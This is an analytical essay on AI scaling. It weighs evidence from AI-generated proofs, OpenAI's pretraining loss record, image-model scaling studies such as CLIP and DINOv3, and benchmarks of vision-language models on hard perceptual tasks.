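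On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson covers them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, a sum that differs from the better-known determinant only in its plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate a determinant quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for a permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

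On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Every square matrix of complex numbers maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether something similar holds in the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum mechanics, where any closed subspace other than zero and the whole space can take the place of the line. Claude's paper constructs a counterexample. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Because the paper is short, mathematicians can judge for themselves whether it contains a new idea, which is hard to do with 17 million lines of Lean.

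If a scientific result counts as a breakthrough, then present AI systems have produced several, and the simplest form of the doubters' claim, that scaling cannot produce breakthroughs, is false. A doubter can still argue that proving a theorem is not the same as inventing a technology, or that these systems succeeded because of something other than scale.

### Theorems and technologies

None of these proofs is a technology. Programmers can learn from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture which improvements to stop looking for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis won't make phones work any better, because engineers could already act as if the hypothesis were true.

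Other results from the same year are useful in themselves. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of working with ordinary computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task. Astra finishes about twice as many tasks per hour, though it still fails more than a quarter of them. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more security flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume.

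Finding and fixing security flaws on that scale counts as a technology by any economic standard. But the work is done on a screen, where a test can often show whether the result is right, so it isn't evidence against LeCun's complaint about household robots.

### How much of the credit belongs to scale

In early 2025, a new kind of training did more for OpenAI than a larger model did, and two of its releases come close to a controlled comparison. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a larger model trained mostly in the familiar way. Headlines had already declared scaling dead the previous autumn, and many people took the disappointing release as confirmation, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but scored 149 for capability against GPT-4o's 127. Much of that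 gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. According to its *Trends in AI*, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

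But that change also used a lot more compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Progress sped up on three of Epoch's four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks, which would mean that the gains from the new method were partly specific to what the models had practised.

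The companies also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests that each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the new method gave each company one lasting increase in speed, and more compute has kept progress going at the new rate.

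Teams of agents turn compute into results in another way. Suppose one attempt at a proof has a probability p of succeeding, and a proof-checker can recognize success. With N independent attempts:

chance of at least one proof = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that one attempt produces a proof, is one in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Real agents' attempts aren't independent because they share what they find, which can help them or lead them all to pursue the same wrong approach. But the formula shows why adding agents is useless if p is practically zero, so pretraining and reinforcement learning have to make the model good enough first. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 10,000 answers to believe.

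Even within pretraining, the effects of scale and method are hard to separate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, which is less than a doubling in efficiency each year. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grew fivefold a year over the same period.

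Patel and Han warn against reading that comparison as an easy win for compute, although it looks like one. They think the main achievement of model research was to make larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small tests can also miss gains that appear only at large scale. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports that new algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023 saved a larger proportion of compute in larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accordingly gives much higher estimates, with the compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten, though it calls these estimates very uncertain.

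### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which outsiders had never seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) restates the scaling hypothesis for the present day. He argues that AI developers use many techniques, but most of them harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data.

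The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the test. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

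Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out how little pretraining loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, so people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI. The loss has since begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report two straight-line fits by the evaluation group METR, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

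A scaling law predicts the opposite. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the gap above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller. For small changes:

yearly fall in loss ≈ b × ln(g) × gap

The exponent b is the one in the scaling law. If b stays the same and the gap is no larger than before, the fall can become 7.1 times as steep only if ln(g) becomes 7.1 times as large, so yearly growth has to rise from g to g^7.1. Here g measures growth in "effective" compute, which includes gains from better methods. For example, a new way of filtering data that gives the same loss for a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the compute.

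| Yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Yearly growth needed since |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 18 times |
| 2 times | about 137 times |
| 3 times | about 2,400 times |
| 5 times | about 92,000 times |

If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, like that of the industry's leading models, compute alone could not explain the change. Sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, grow only about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the improvement would have to come from better methods, including any that changed the exponent itself.

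But OpenAI's pretraining had probably been growing much more slowly than that. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cites its president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power it already had available. Two years of fivefold annual growth in compute would give a factor of 25, and two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency would give another 9, for a total of 225. If effective compute had previously been doubling each year, that is enough to explain the steeper fall without any speedup in research. Compute would still supply a factor of only 25 towards the 137 required, so better methods would have to supply a factor of at least five.

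If the earlier growth was only 1.5 times a year, the factor of 25 from compute alone would be enough. The record plots loss against date and lacks the figures that would settle this. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute.

The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a larger list of tokens, which tends to make each token longer and harder to predict. If the company did not correct for this, the measurements understate the improvement before 2026. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. A developer could also lower its loss on code by training on more code.

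A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that models are improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of capability show no such change. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that is worse at prediction but good at reasoning at length could keep up with a better predictor that gains less from long reasoning. Kaplan, who released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, but he still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

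Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. In that case, scaling could supply some of the ideas that Sutskever and Hassabis think may be missing. Patel and Han, crediting the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, note that many past improvements in training data look like the kind an AI could find, since it could train small models on different datasets and keep whichever dataset scored best. A better principle of generalization would be harder to find this way, because a small experiment would first need a score that distinguishes between Sutskever's two students.

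## How image recognition improves with more data and compute

The doubters mostly accept that more compute helps with code and mathematics, but they expect it to help less with perception. Researchers have studied scaling in image recognition longer than in any other part of perception, using labeled images, captioned images and images alone.

### Three ways to train an image model

Most recent image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. At that patch size, a picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model produces a list of numbers, called features, for each patch and for the whole picture. Other programs can use these features to name objects, trace their outlines or estimate distance.

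In supervised training, each picture has a category label, and the model learns to predict it. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Google's private JFT-3B has around 3 billion pictures in about 30,000 categories, according to *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023). A single label leaves out most of what is in a picture. A photo labelled "dog" teaches the model little about the sofa under the dog, or where the dog ends and the sofa begins.

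OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for text. A batch of 1,000 captioned pictures has a million possible picture-caption pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct. Training makes the two lists of numbers more alike for the correct pairs and less alike for the other 999,000.

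CLIP can then classify pictures without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). A user writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a plane", and the program picks the one whose numbers best match the picture's. On ImageNet, CLIP was as accurate as ResNet-50, a standard older model, without using any of the 1.28 million pictures that ResNet-50 had trained on. The team had first tried predicting each caption word by word, but matching whole captions was about 12 times as efficient. That supports LeCun's view that predicting every detail wastes compute, although CLIP still depends on human-written text.

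DINO uses no text at all. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, in repeated steps:

1. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a picture.
2. The student processes every crop, while the teacher processes only the large ones.
3. Each network gives its crop a probability of belonging to each of many categories, which have no names and take shape during training.
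4. The program adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop come closer to the teacher's for another.
5. The teacher's parameters move towards the student's by at most 0.4% of the difference.

A crop showing only a dog's ear must therefore lead to the same answer as one showing most of the dog. The two networks could also agree perfectly by giving the same answer for every picture. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no category can dominate, and sharpens them so that the probabilities can't all become equal.

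DINO predicts an abstract description of a picture rather than its pixels, as LeCun recommends, and it learns where objects end without anyone marking their outlines. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks taken from DINO's attention patterns scored 45.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true outlines, compared with 27.3 for masks from a model trained with labels. DINO doesn't learn what objects are called, so to test it on ImageNet, researchers freeze the model and use labelled pictures to fit a simple classifier to its features. Its best accuracy by this method was 80.1%.

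### Larger models trained with labels

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) tested vision transformers of several sizes on 300 million labelled pictures. The transformers needed between a quarter and half of the compute that older networks needed for the same accuracy, and the gains did not level off within the range tried. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) went up to 2 billion parameters and reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet. With only ten labelled pictures per category, or 10,000 in all, the model reached 84.86%. *Vision Transformer* (2022), a review, reports that moving from 300 million to 3 billion pictures helped a medium-sized and a large model by about the same factor.

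Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, then trained a model more than five times the size of any earlier one of its kind. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, list its scores beside those of two predecessors, all using a simple classifier on frozen features:

| Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
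| about 2 billion | 89.0% | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| about 4 billion | 89.3% | 81.6% | 71.5% |
| 22 billion | 89.5% | 83.8% | 74.3% |

An elevenfold increase in size removed only about 5% of the errors on ImageNet, but about 24% on ImageNet-A and 15% on ObjectNet, two collections of deliberately difficult pictures. Someone who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that scaling had nearly stopped working.

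ImageNet accuracy was likely to level off early. *Getting ViT in Shape* estimates an exponent of about 0.65 for the effect of data on image models. At that rate, ten times the data cuts the error above the floor to 22% of its former size, whereas the exponent of 0.34 common for language models would leave 46%. A higher exponent therefore brings large gains at first and small ones later, when the model is already close to the floor. Wrong labels could account for part of ImageNet's floor, but probably not all of it, since the same three models gained only 0.3 points on a relabelled version.

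### The price of a rare concept

A test such as ImageNet covers things that people photograph often. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how much a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. For each of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, they counted the training examples that had the concept in both the caption and the picture. Across ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples.

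The worm snake, a small burrowing snake, was among the rarest concepts they found. Suppose a model recognizes it 20% of the time after seeing 100 examples and gains 15 points for each tenfold increase. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one in the study:

accuracy = −10 + 15 × log₁₀(number of examples)

| Worm-snake examples | Accuracy | Extra examples for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
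| 100 | 20% | |
| 1,000 | 35% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 900,000 |

If the 100 examples came from a collection of 400 million web pictures, worm snakes make up one picture in 4 million. A developer who just gathered more web pictures would need 4 trillion to get a million worm snakes. A collection of 100 billion would contain only about 25,000, enough for 56%. A person could probably learn to recognize a worm snake from a page in a field guide. The finding therefore supports Sutskever and the other critics who say that models learn inefficiently.

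This relationship is milder than an ordinary scaling law, though the word "exponential" makes it sound worse. Here, each 15-point gain takes ten times as many examples as the one before. On a power-law curve, the multiple needed for each equal gain grows as the error shrinks. The straight line can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%. The shortage is also specific to worm snakes, so a developer could get pictures from a reptile collection instead of downloading 4 trillion pictures. That works for any gap, but only if the developer knows about it.

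The study compared different concepts, so rare ones might have been harder for reasons other than their rarity. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that training pictures resembled the test pictures, by removing the 50 million most similar pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy dropped, but the pattern remained, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions. Some of the inefficiency comes from poor data. The picture and caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

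They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as the models improved.

### One hundred billion pairs

Google ran a more direct experiment on the amount of data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP-style models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs from the web. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model with the smallest set saw each pair about 100 times. This kept compute equal and changed only the variety of the data. The error rates are for the largest model, which had about 600 million parameters:

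| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Bird species, from ten examples each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Where in the world a household photo was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference overall on the standard tests. It did significantly improve results on pictures from different parts of the world, and identifying where household photos were taken improved by as much in this step as in the previous one. Languages that are rare online also gained more than common ones. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the data, so the number of Telugu pairs rose from about 3.6 million to 36 million. The worm-snake calculation would predict this pattern, since the smaller sets already had plenty of pictures of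 dogs and cars.

Besides adding data, Wang and colleagues repeated examples from seven of the rare languages until each made up 1% of the training mix. Results in those languages improved considerably, with only a slight loss in the common ones. Training on 5 billion pairs that CLIP had selected for quality improved results on the standard tests but worsened them on cultural diversity.

More compute improved results on every type of task, even when the models trained on the same pairs again. The fitted floor for zero-shot ImageNet error also fell as the data became more varied, from 26.7% to 24.5% and then 23.3%, so a floor measured on one dataset was not a limit of the method. But when the team connected its image models to a language model and trained the combination on other tasks, the average score rose only from 75.1 with 1 billion pairs to 75.3 with 100 billion.

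*TuringViT* (2026) increased its carefully selected data from 20 million to 850 million pairs and found steady power-law gains on six classification tests, with no sign of levelling off. Compute rose along with the data, so both could have contributed. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) increased its training examples from 1 billion to 8 billion and found that most of the improvement in captioning and question answering came before 4 billion.

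### Pictures without captions

Self-supervised image models had long trailed CLIP at answering questions about pictures, but they had also trained on less varied data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, trained both kinds of model on the same 2 billion web pictures, giving only CLIP the captions. The models had 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The team connected each one to the same language model and averaged its scores on 16 sets of questions.

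CLIP's scores largely stopped improving after 3 billion parameters. The self-supervised models, called Web-DINO, kept improving by a nearly constant amount with each doubling in size and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. When the largest model was shown more pictures, its scores on questions about visual detail and general knowledge stopped improving after about 2 billion pictures, but its scores on reading text and charts were still rising at 8 billion.

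One explanation for how a model can learn to read without captions is that web pictures contain many signs, labels and diagrams. Fan and colleagues tested this by training a model with 2 billion parameters on only the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, about 26 million of 2 billion. The model scored 40.4 on reading text and charts, up from 26.8 when trained on all the pictures, and beat a CLIP model of the same size that had also trained on all of them.

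DINOv3, Meta's largest self-supervised image model, was trained on a large, carefully selected set of pictures. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion Instagram pictures, selected about 1.7 billion that covered visual concepts evenly, and added others that resembled those in standard datasets. In shorter test runs, training on the final mix gave 87.0% accuracy at identifying plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for unselected pictures. Nobody labelled the Instagram pictures, but the researchers guided the training by choosing which datasets to imitate, and that choice may have raised scores on some of the tests.

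Scaling DINOv3 to 6.7 billion parameters initially made it worse at segmentation, which means assigning every part of a picture to a category such as road or sky. After about 200,000 training steps, its segmentation accuracy declined and eventually fell below its early level, even as its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising. The features of individual patches were becoming too similar to the summary of the whole picture, so they lost information about what was where.

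The team fixed this with Gram anchoring. For a picture of 256 patches, the program calculates how similar each patch's features are to every other's, which gives a table of 65,536 numbers. It makes the same table using a version of the model from before the decline, then penalizes the squared differences between the two tables. The features can keep changing as long as the pattern of similarities stays the same. The segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while the ImageNet score fell by about 0.2 points. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects of anchoring vary with the size of the model and the earlier version it copies, so other models may not benefit in the same way.

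Siméoni and colleagues compared the finished model with other self-supervised models and with two trained on captions, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder:

| Model | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Segmentation | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | pictures | 87.3% | 66.4% | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO | pictures | 85.9% | 69.7% | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv3 | pictures | 88.4% | 79.0% | 55.9 | 0.309 |
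| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 38.9 | 0.590 |

Training with captions still gives models a small advantage in naming things, but training on images alone can make them much better at outlining objects and estimating distances. Web-DINO is almost the same size as DINOv3 but scores 13 points lower on segmentation, and it also trails DINOv2, which has only 1.1 billion parameters. At the size of the two larger models, data selection and training method clearly mattered a great deal.

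### Similarity to the brain

Larger image models might also process pictures more as a brain does. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people looking at pictures. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts the recorded responses from the model's features. They measured similarity as the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures, allowing for noise in the recordings. Similarity rose with compute, the number of training pictures and model size, but levelled off in every kind of recording, soonest for model size.

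Similarity to the brain and skill at a task are different things, so this is weak evidence for a doubter's claim that scaling has run its course in vision. Gokce and colleagues found that DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP are about equally similar to the brain, yet DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by almost 13 points on ObjectNet. DINOv3 also identifies species correctly 89.8% of the time on a test that most people would do badly on. There is little reason to expect improvement at such a task to make a model more like a human brain.

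Similarity to the brain and accuracy on ImageNet can even move in opposite directions. Further training on brain recordings raised a small model's average similarity from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but four other models showed the same pattern. Measures of a model's quality can also diverge outside neuroscience. In *TESSERA v2* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, reaching a given level of usefulness took two to five times as much compute when models were chosen by their pretraining loss as when they were chosen by their performance on real tasks.

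The height of the plateau also depends on how many recordings are available. Fitting the formula to more recordings steadily raised the similarity scores, with no change to the image models. None of this shows that task performance will keep rising, and the study used only still pictures. Its more useful result for the doubters is that brain recordings raised similarity after ordinary training had stopped raising it. Gokce and colleagues therefore attribute the plateau to what the models were trained to do, rather than to their design.

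### Self-supervision needs scale too

Self-supervised vision, an alternative to training on captions, also benefits from scaling. Web-DINO overtook CLIP only in its largest versions. When Fan and colleagues trained the same designs on ImageNet alone, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones, so the method needed large, varied data before extra parameters helped. They write that their results echo Sutton's "bitter lesson". LeCun co-wrote the paper, which favours scaling, though of a kind of learning he has long supported.

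Small self-supervised models benefit as well. Meta used the full DINOv3 as a fixed teacher for models with 21 million to 800 million parameters, and one with 300 million came close to the original on many tasks. A university laboratory that could not afford to train the full model can run the 300-million-parameter version.

The doubters are still right that scale was not enough by itself, since DINOv3 needed selected data and a new training method to avoid getting worse. But those improvements made a larger model worth training, much as better designs did for language models. Image-only training has also used less data so far. DINOv3's main run processed about 4 billion pictures, counting repeats, while the largest Perception Encoder processed 86 billion pictures with captions.

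## Whether larger models get better at hard perceptual tasks

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it can respond to a question such as how many cups are on a table, which image models such as CLIP and DINOv3 can't do. Developers usually build one by connecting an image model, called the vision encoder, to a language model. Researchers can test these models on skills that people find easy but that take more than naming objects, such as counting, judging position and following a line. If scaling helps less with perception than with code, as the doubters expect, larger models should improve less on these hard perceptual tasks than on coding tasks.

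### How a picture becomes tokens

A typical vision-language model answers a question in four steps:

1. A program resizes the picture or cuts it into tiles.
2. The vision encoder divides the result into patches and computes features for each one.
3. A small network merges neighbouring patches and converts their features into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside words.
4. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question, and writes an answer.

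InternVL and QwenVL, two families of open models, turn pictures into tokens differently. InternVL cuts a picture into square tiles 448 pixels wide. Its encoder produces features for 1,024 patches per tile, which the model merges into 256 tokens. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 12 tiles plus a small copy of the whole picture, so no picture could get more than 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens. QwenVL resizes the whole picture and merges patches in groups of four, so larger pictures get more tokens. In the same tests, its pictures got from about 37 to 15,000 tokens each.

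Detail can disappear at any of the first three steps. Some of the test pictures were about 4,000 pixels wide. If a program shrinks one to 224 pixels, a road sign that was 100 pixels wide becomes less than 6 pixels wide, under half the width of a typical patch. A larger language model can't read lettering that was lost in the shrinking. The encoder may also leave out details that its training never rewarded. A long curved line crosses many patches, so the language model receives it in pieces and has to work out which ones join up.

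### What a fitted floor means

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models from five series, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about high-resolution pictures. They repeated the questions with the pictures at several sizes, which gave them 650 error rates. They then fitted a scaling law with a separate term for each resource:

error = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ R^β

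N is the number of parameters in the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. The fitting program tries 55 floors between 0.1% and 99.9%. For each floor, it adjusts the exponents and finds the best A and B, then it keeps the combination whose predictions are closest to the measured errors. The floor is therefore an extrapolation that nobody has observed directly.

The benchmarks label each question as perception or reasoning, and the team made 40 separate fits for the two kinds:

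| | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean floor | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| Median floor | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fits with a floor of 1% or less | 72% | 53% |
| Fits with a floor of 20% or more | 20% | 33% |

Both medians are the lowest value that the search allowed, so the means differ because of a minority of fits with high floors, which were more common for reasoning. Average accuracy also stayed below 20% on 42.2% of the reasoning questions but only 26.5% of the perception questions. These results count against the claim that scaling fails on perception in particular.

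This is weak evidence, though. The percentages in the table imply five high floors among 25 perception fits and five among 15 reasoning fits. The formula also can't distinguish a blurred enlargement from a sharp original when both get the same number of tokens, which often happens with InternVL because it chooses its tiles mainly by the shape of a picture. The formula fits InternVL worst on V* Bench, a test of tiny details in crowded scenes, where it explains only 51% to 59% of the variation in error.

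Errors can fall very slowly even when the fitted floor is near zero. On TreeBench, which tests models on small objects in cluttered scenes, the fitted floor was 0.1% for the InternVL2.5 series and 50% for InternVL3.5. Yet at 6.6 billion parameters the two curves predict similar errors, about 58% and 55%. The InternVL2.5 curve has an exponent for model size of only 0.057, so halving the error would take a language model about 190,000 times larger.

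The skill a question requires matters more than its label. Zhao and colleagues also fitted floors for 33 combinations of skill and setting. Skill explained 37% of the variation in those floors, while setting explained 8%. Most of the floors for reading text and identifying objects were practically zero. The highest, 78%, was for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite pictures. A benchmark whose perception questions mostly involve reading text and identifying objects will therefore make perception appear to scale well.

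Lack of ability alone doesn't seem to explain the questions that stayed wrong. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so accuracy below 20% on such a question means that the models tended to pick a particular wrong answer. Between the quarter of tests with the least compute and the quarter with the most, the probability that the models gave to the right answer rose by 1.4 percentage points on these questions, compared with 23.9 points on the questions that did respond to scale.

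### Tests that are too easy or too hard

In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that scaling improved perception less than what they call cognition. They collected 350 Reddit posts that combine a picture with text, and wrote six questions about each. Half the questions test perception, such as naming colours and objects, reading printed words and describing the scene. The rest test understanding of emotions, sarcasm, intentions and causes. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the perception score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and the cognition score from 0.65 to 0.75.

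The contrast looks smaller when measured in errors, which fell by 20% for perception and 29% for cognition. Most perception questions are also easy ones about attributes and objects, which leaves little room for improvement.

The scoring of scene descriptions probably limited the results too. A description counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and people checked. GPT-5 scored 69% on this part, while Qwen2.5-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 74%. This gap more likely comes from the two models mentioning different details than from the small model perceiving scenes better. A model with perfect vision would also lose marks if it mentioned different details from the reference.

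Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, gave models much harder perceptual tasks. Their 500 multiple-choice questions include reading clocks, following tangled lines, fitting jigsaw pieces and finding numbers in a scrambled grid. Three children aged six or seven scored 95.3 out of 100 on average. The open models did badly at every size (B stands for billion parameters):

| Family | Scores |
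|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4B: 34.3; 8B: 38.6; 30B: 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B: 31.7; 8B: 30.3; 14B: 34.1; 38B: 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8B: 23.8; 72B: 30.1; 110B: 29.8 |

Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox". They suspect that a stronger language model relies more on what is typical than on what is in the picture. For example, when a picture shows a cat with five legs, models often count four.

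The evidence that scores peak at 8 billion parameters comes only from Qwen3-VL, and its 2.3-point drop at larger sizes is roughly a dozen questions out of 500. InternVL3.5 peaked at 14 billion, and the two larger LLaVA-NeXT models scored well above the smallest. Many open models did no better than chance at following lines. When small and large models are both mostly guessing, their scores will be similar even if one has learned slightly more.

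The leading companies' models did much better. GPT-4o scored 40.1 and GPT-5 scored 67.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro just behind at 65.5. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27-point gain came from scale. GPT-5 was still 28 points behind the children, and it scored lowest on visual tracking, at 48.

Neither test is well suited to showing gains from scale, because scores on Visual Room 2.0 start close to the practical maximum and open models' scores on KidVis start close to guessing. Gains would be easiest to see between those extremes, where a small improvement in ability changes many answers.

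### When the larger model does worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular skills. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models from four families on 29,386 questions each, with written-out reasoning turned off. They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question. The smaller model gained a point for each question that only it answered correctly and lost a point for each that only the larger model did. They counted a result as inverse scaling when the question type had at least 20 questions and the smaller model ended with a score of at least five.

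This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), and the larger model was ahead in 74.8%. The failure rate was 14.4% on BLINK, a test of visual perception that often uses several pictures at once, compared with 2.3% on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge. That difference supports the doubters' view that perception benefits less reliably from scale.

The largest case of a smaller model beating a larger one involved jigsaw puzzles. Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model got 84% of 150 questions right, and its 30-billion-parameter model got 60%. Only the smaller model got 45 of the questions right, and only the larger one got another 9 right, which is far too lopsided to be luck. In the Molmo 2 family, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one on the same puzzles by 79.3% to 58.7%.

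Many of the smaller cases could be due to luck. If two equally good models disagree on 40 questions, the smaller one will finish at least five points ahead about 21% of the time by chance. Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. Some of the answer keys were also wrong or ambiguous. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that the larger model had apparently failed and judged that it had really failed 84.3% of them.

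The declines were rarest between the smallest and largest models in a family, where they should be most common if size itself caused them. Saxena and colleagues found 9 declines in 666 such comparisons, or 1.4%. In 87% of the combinations of family and question type that had any declines, accuracy went up and down as size increased rather than falling steadily. This suggests that something went wrong in training particular models, since models in the same family can differ in their training data and vision encoders.

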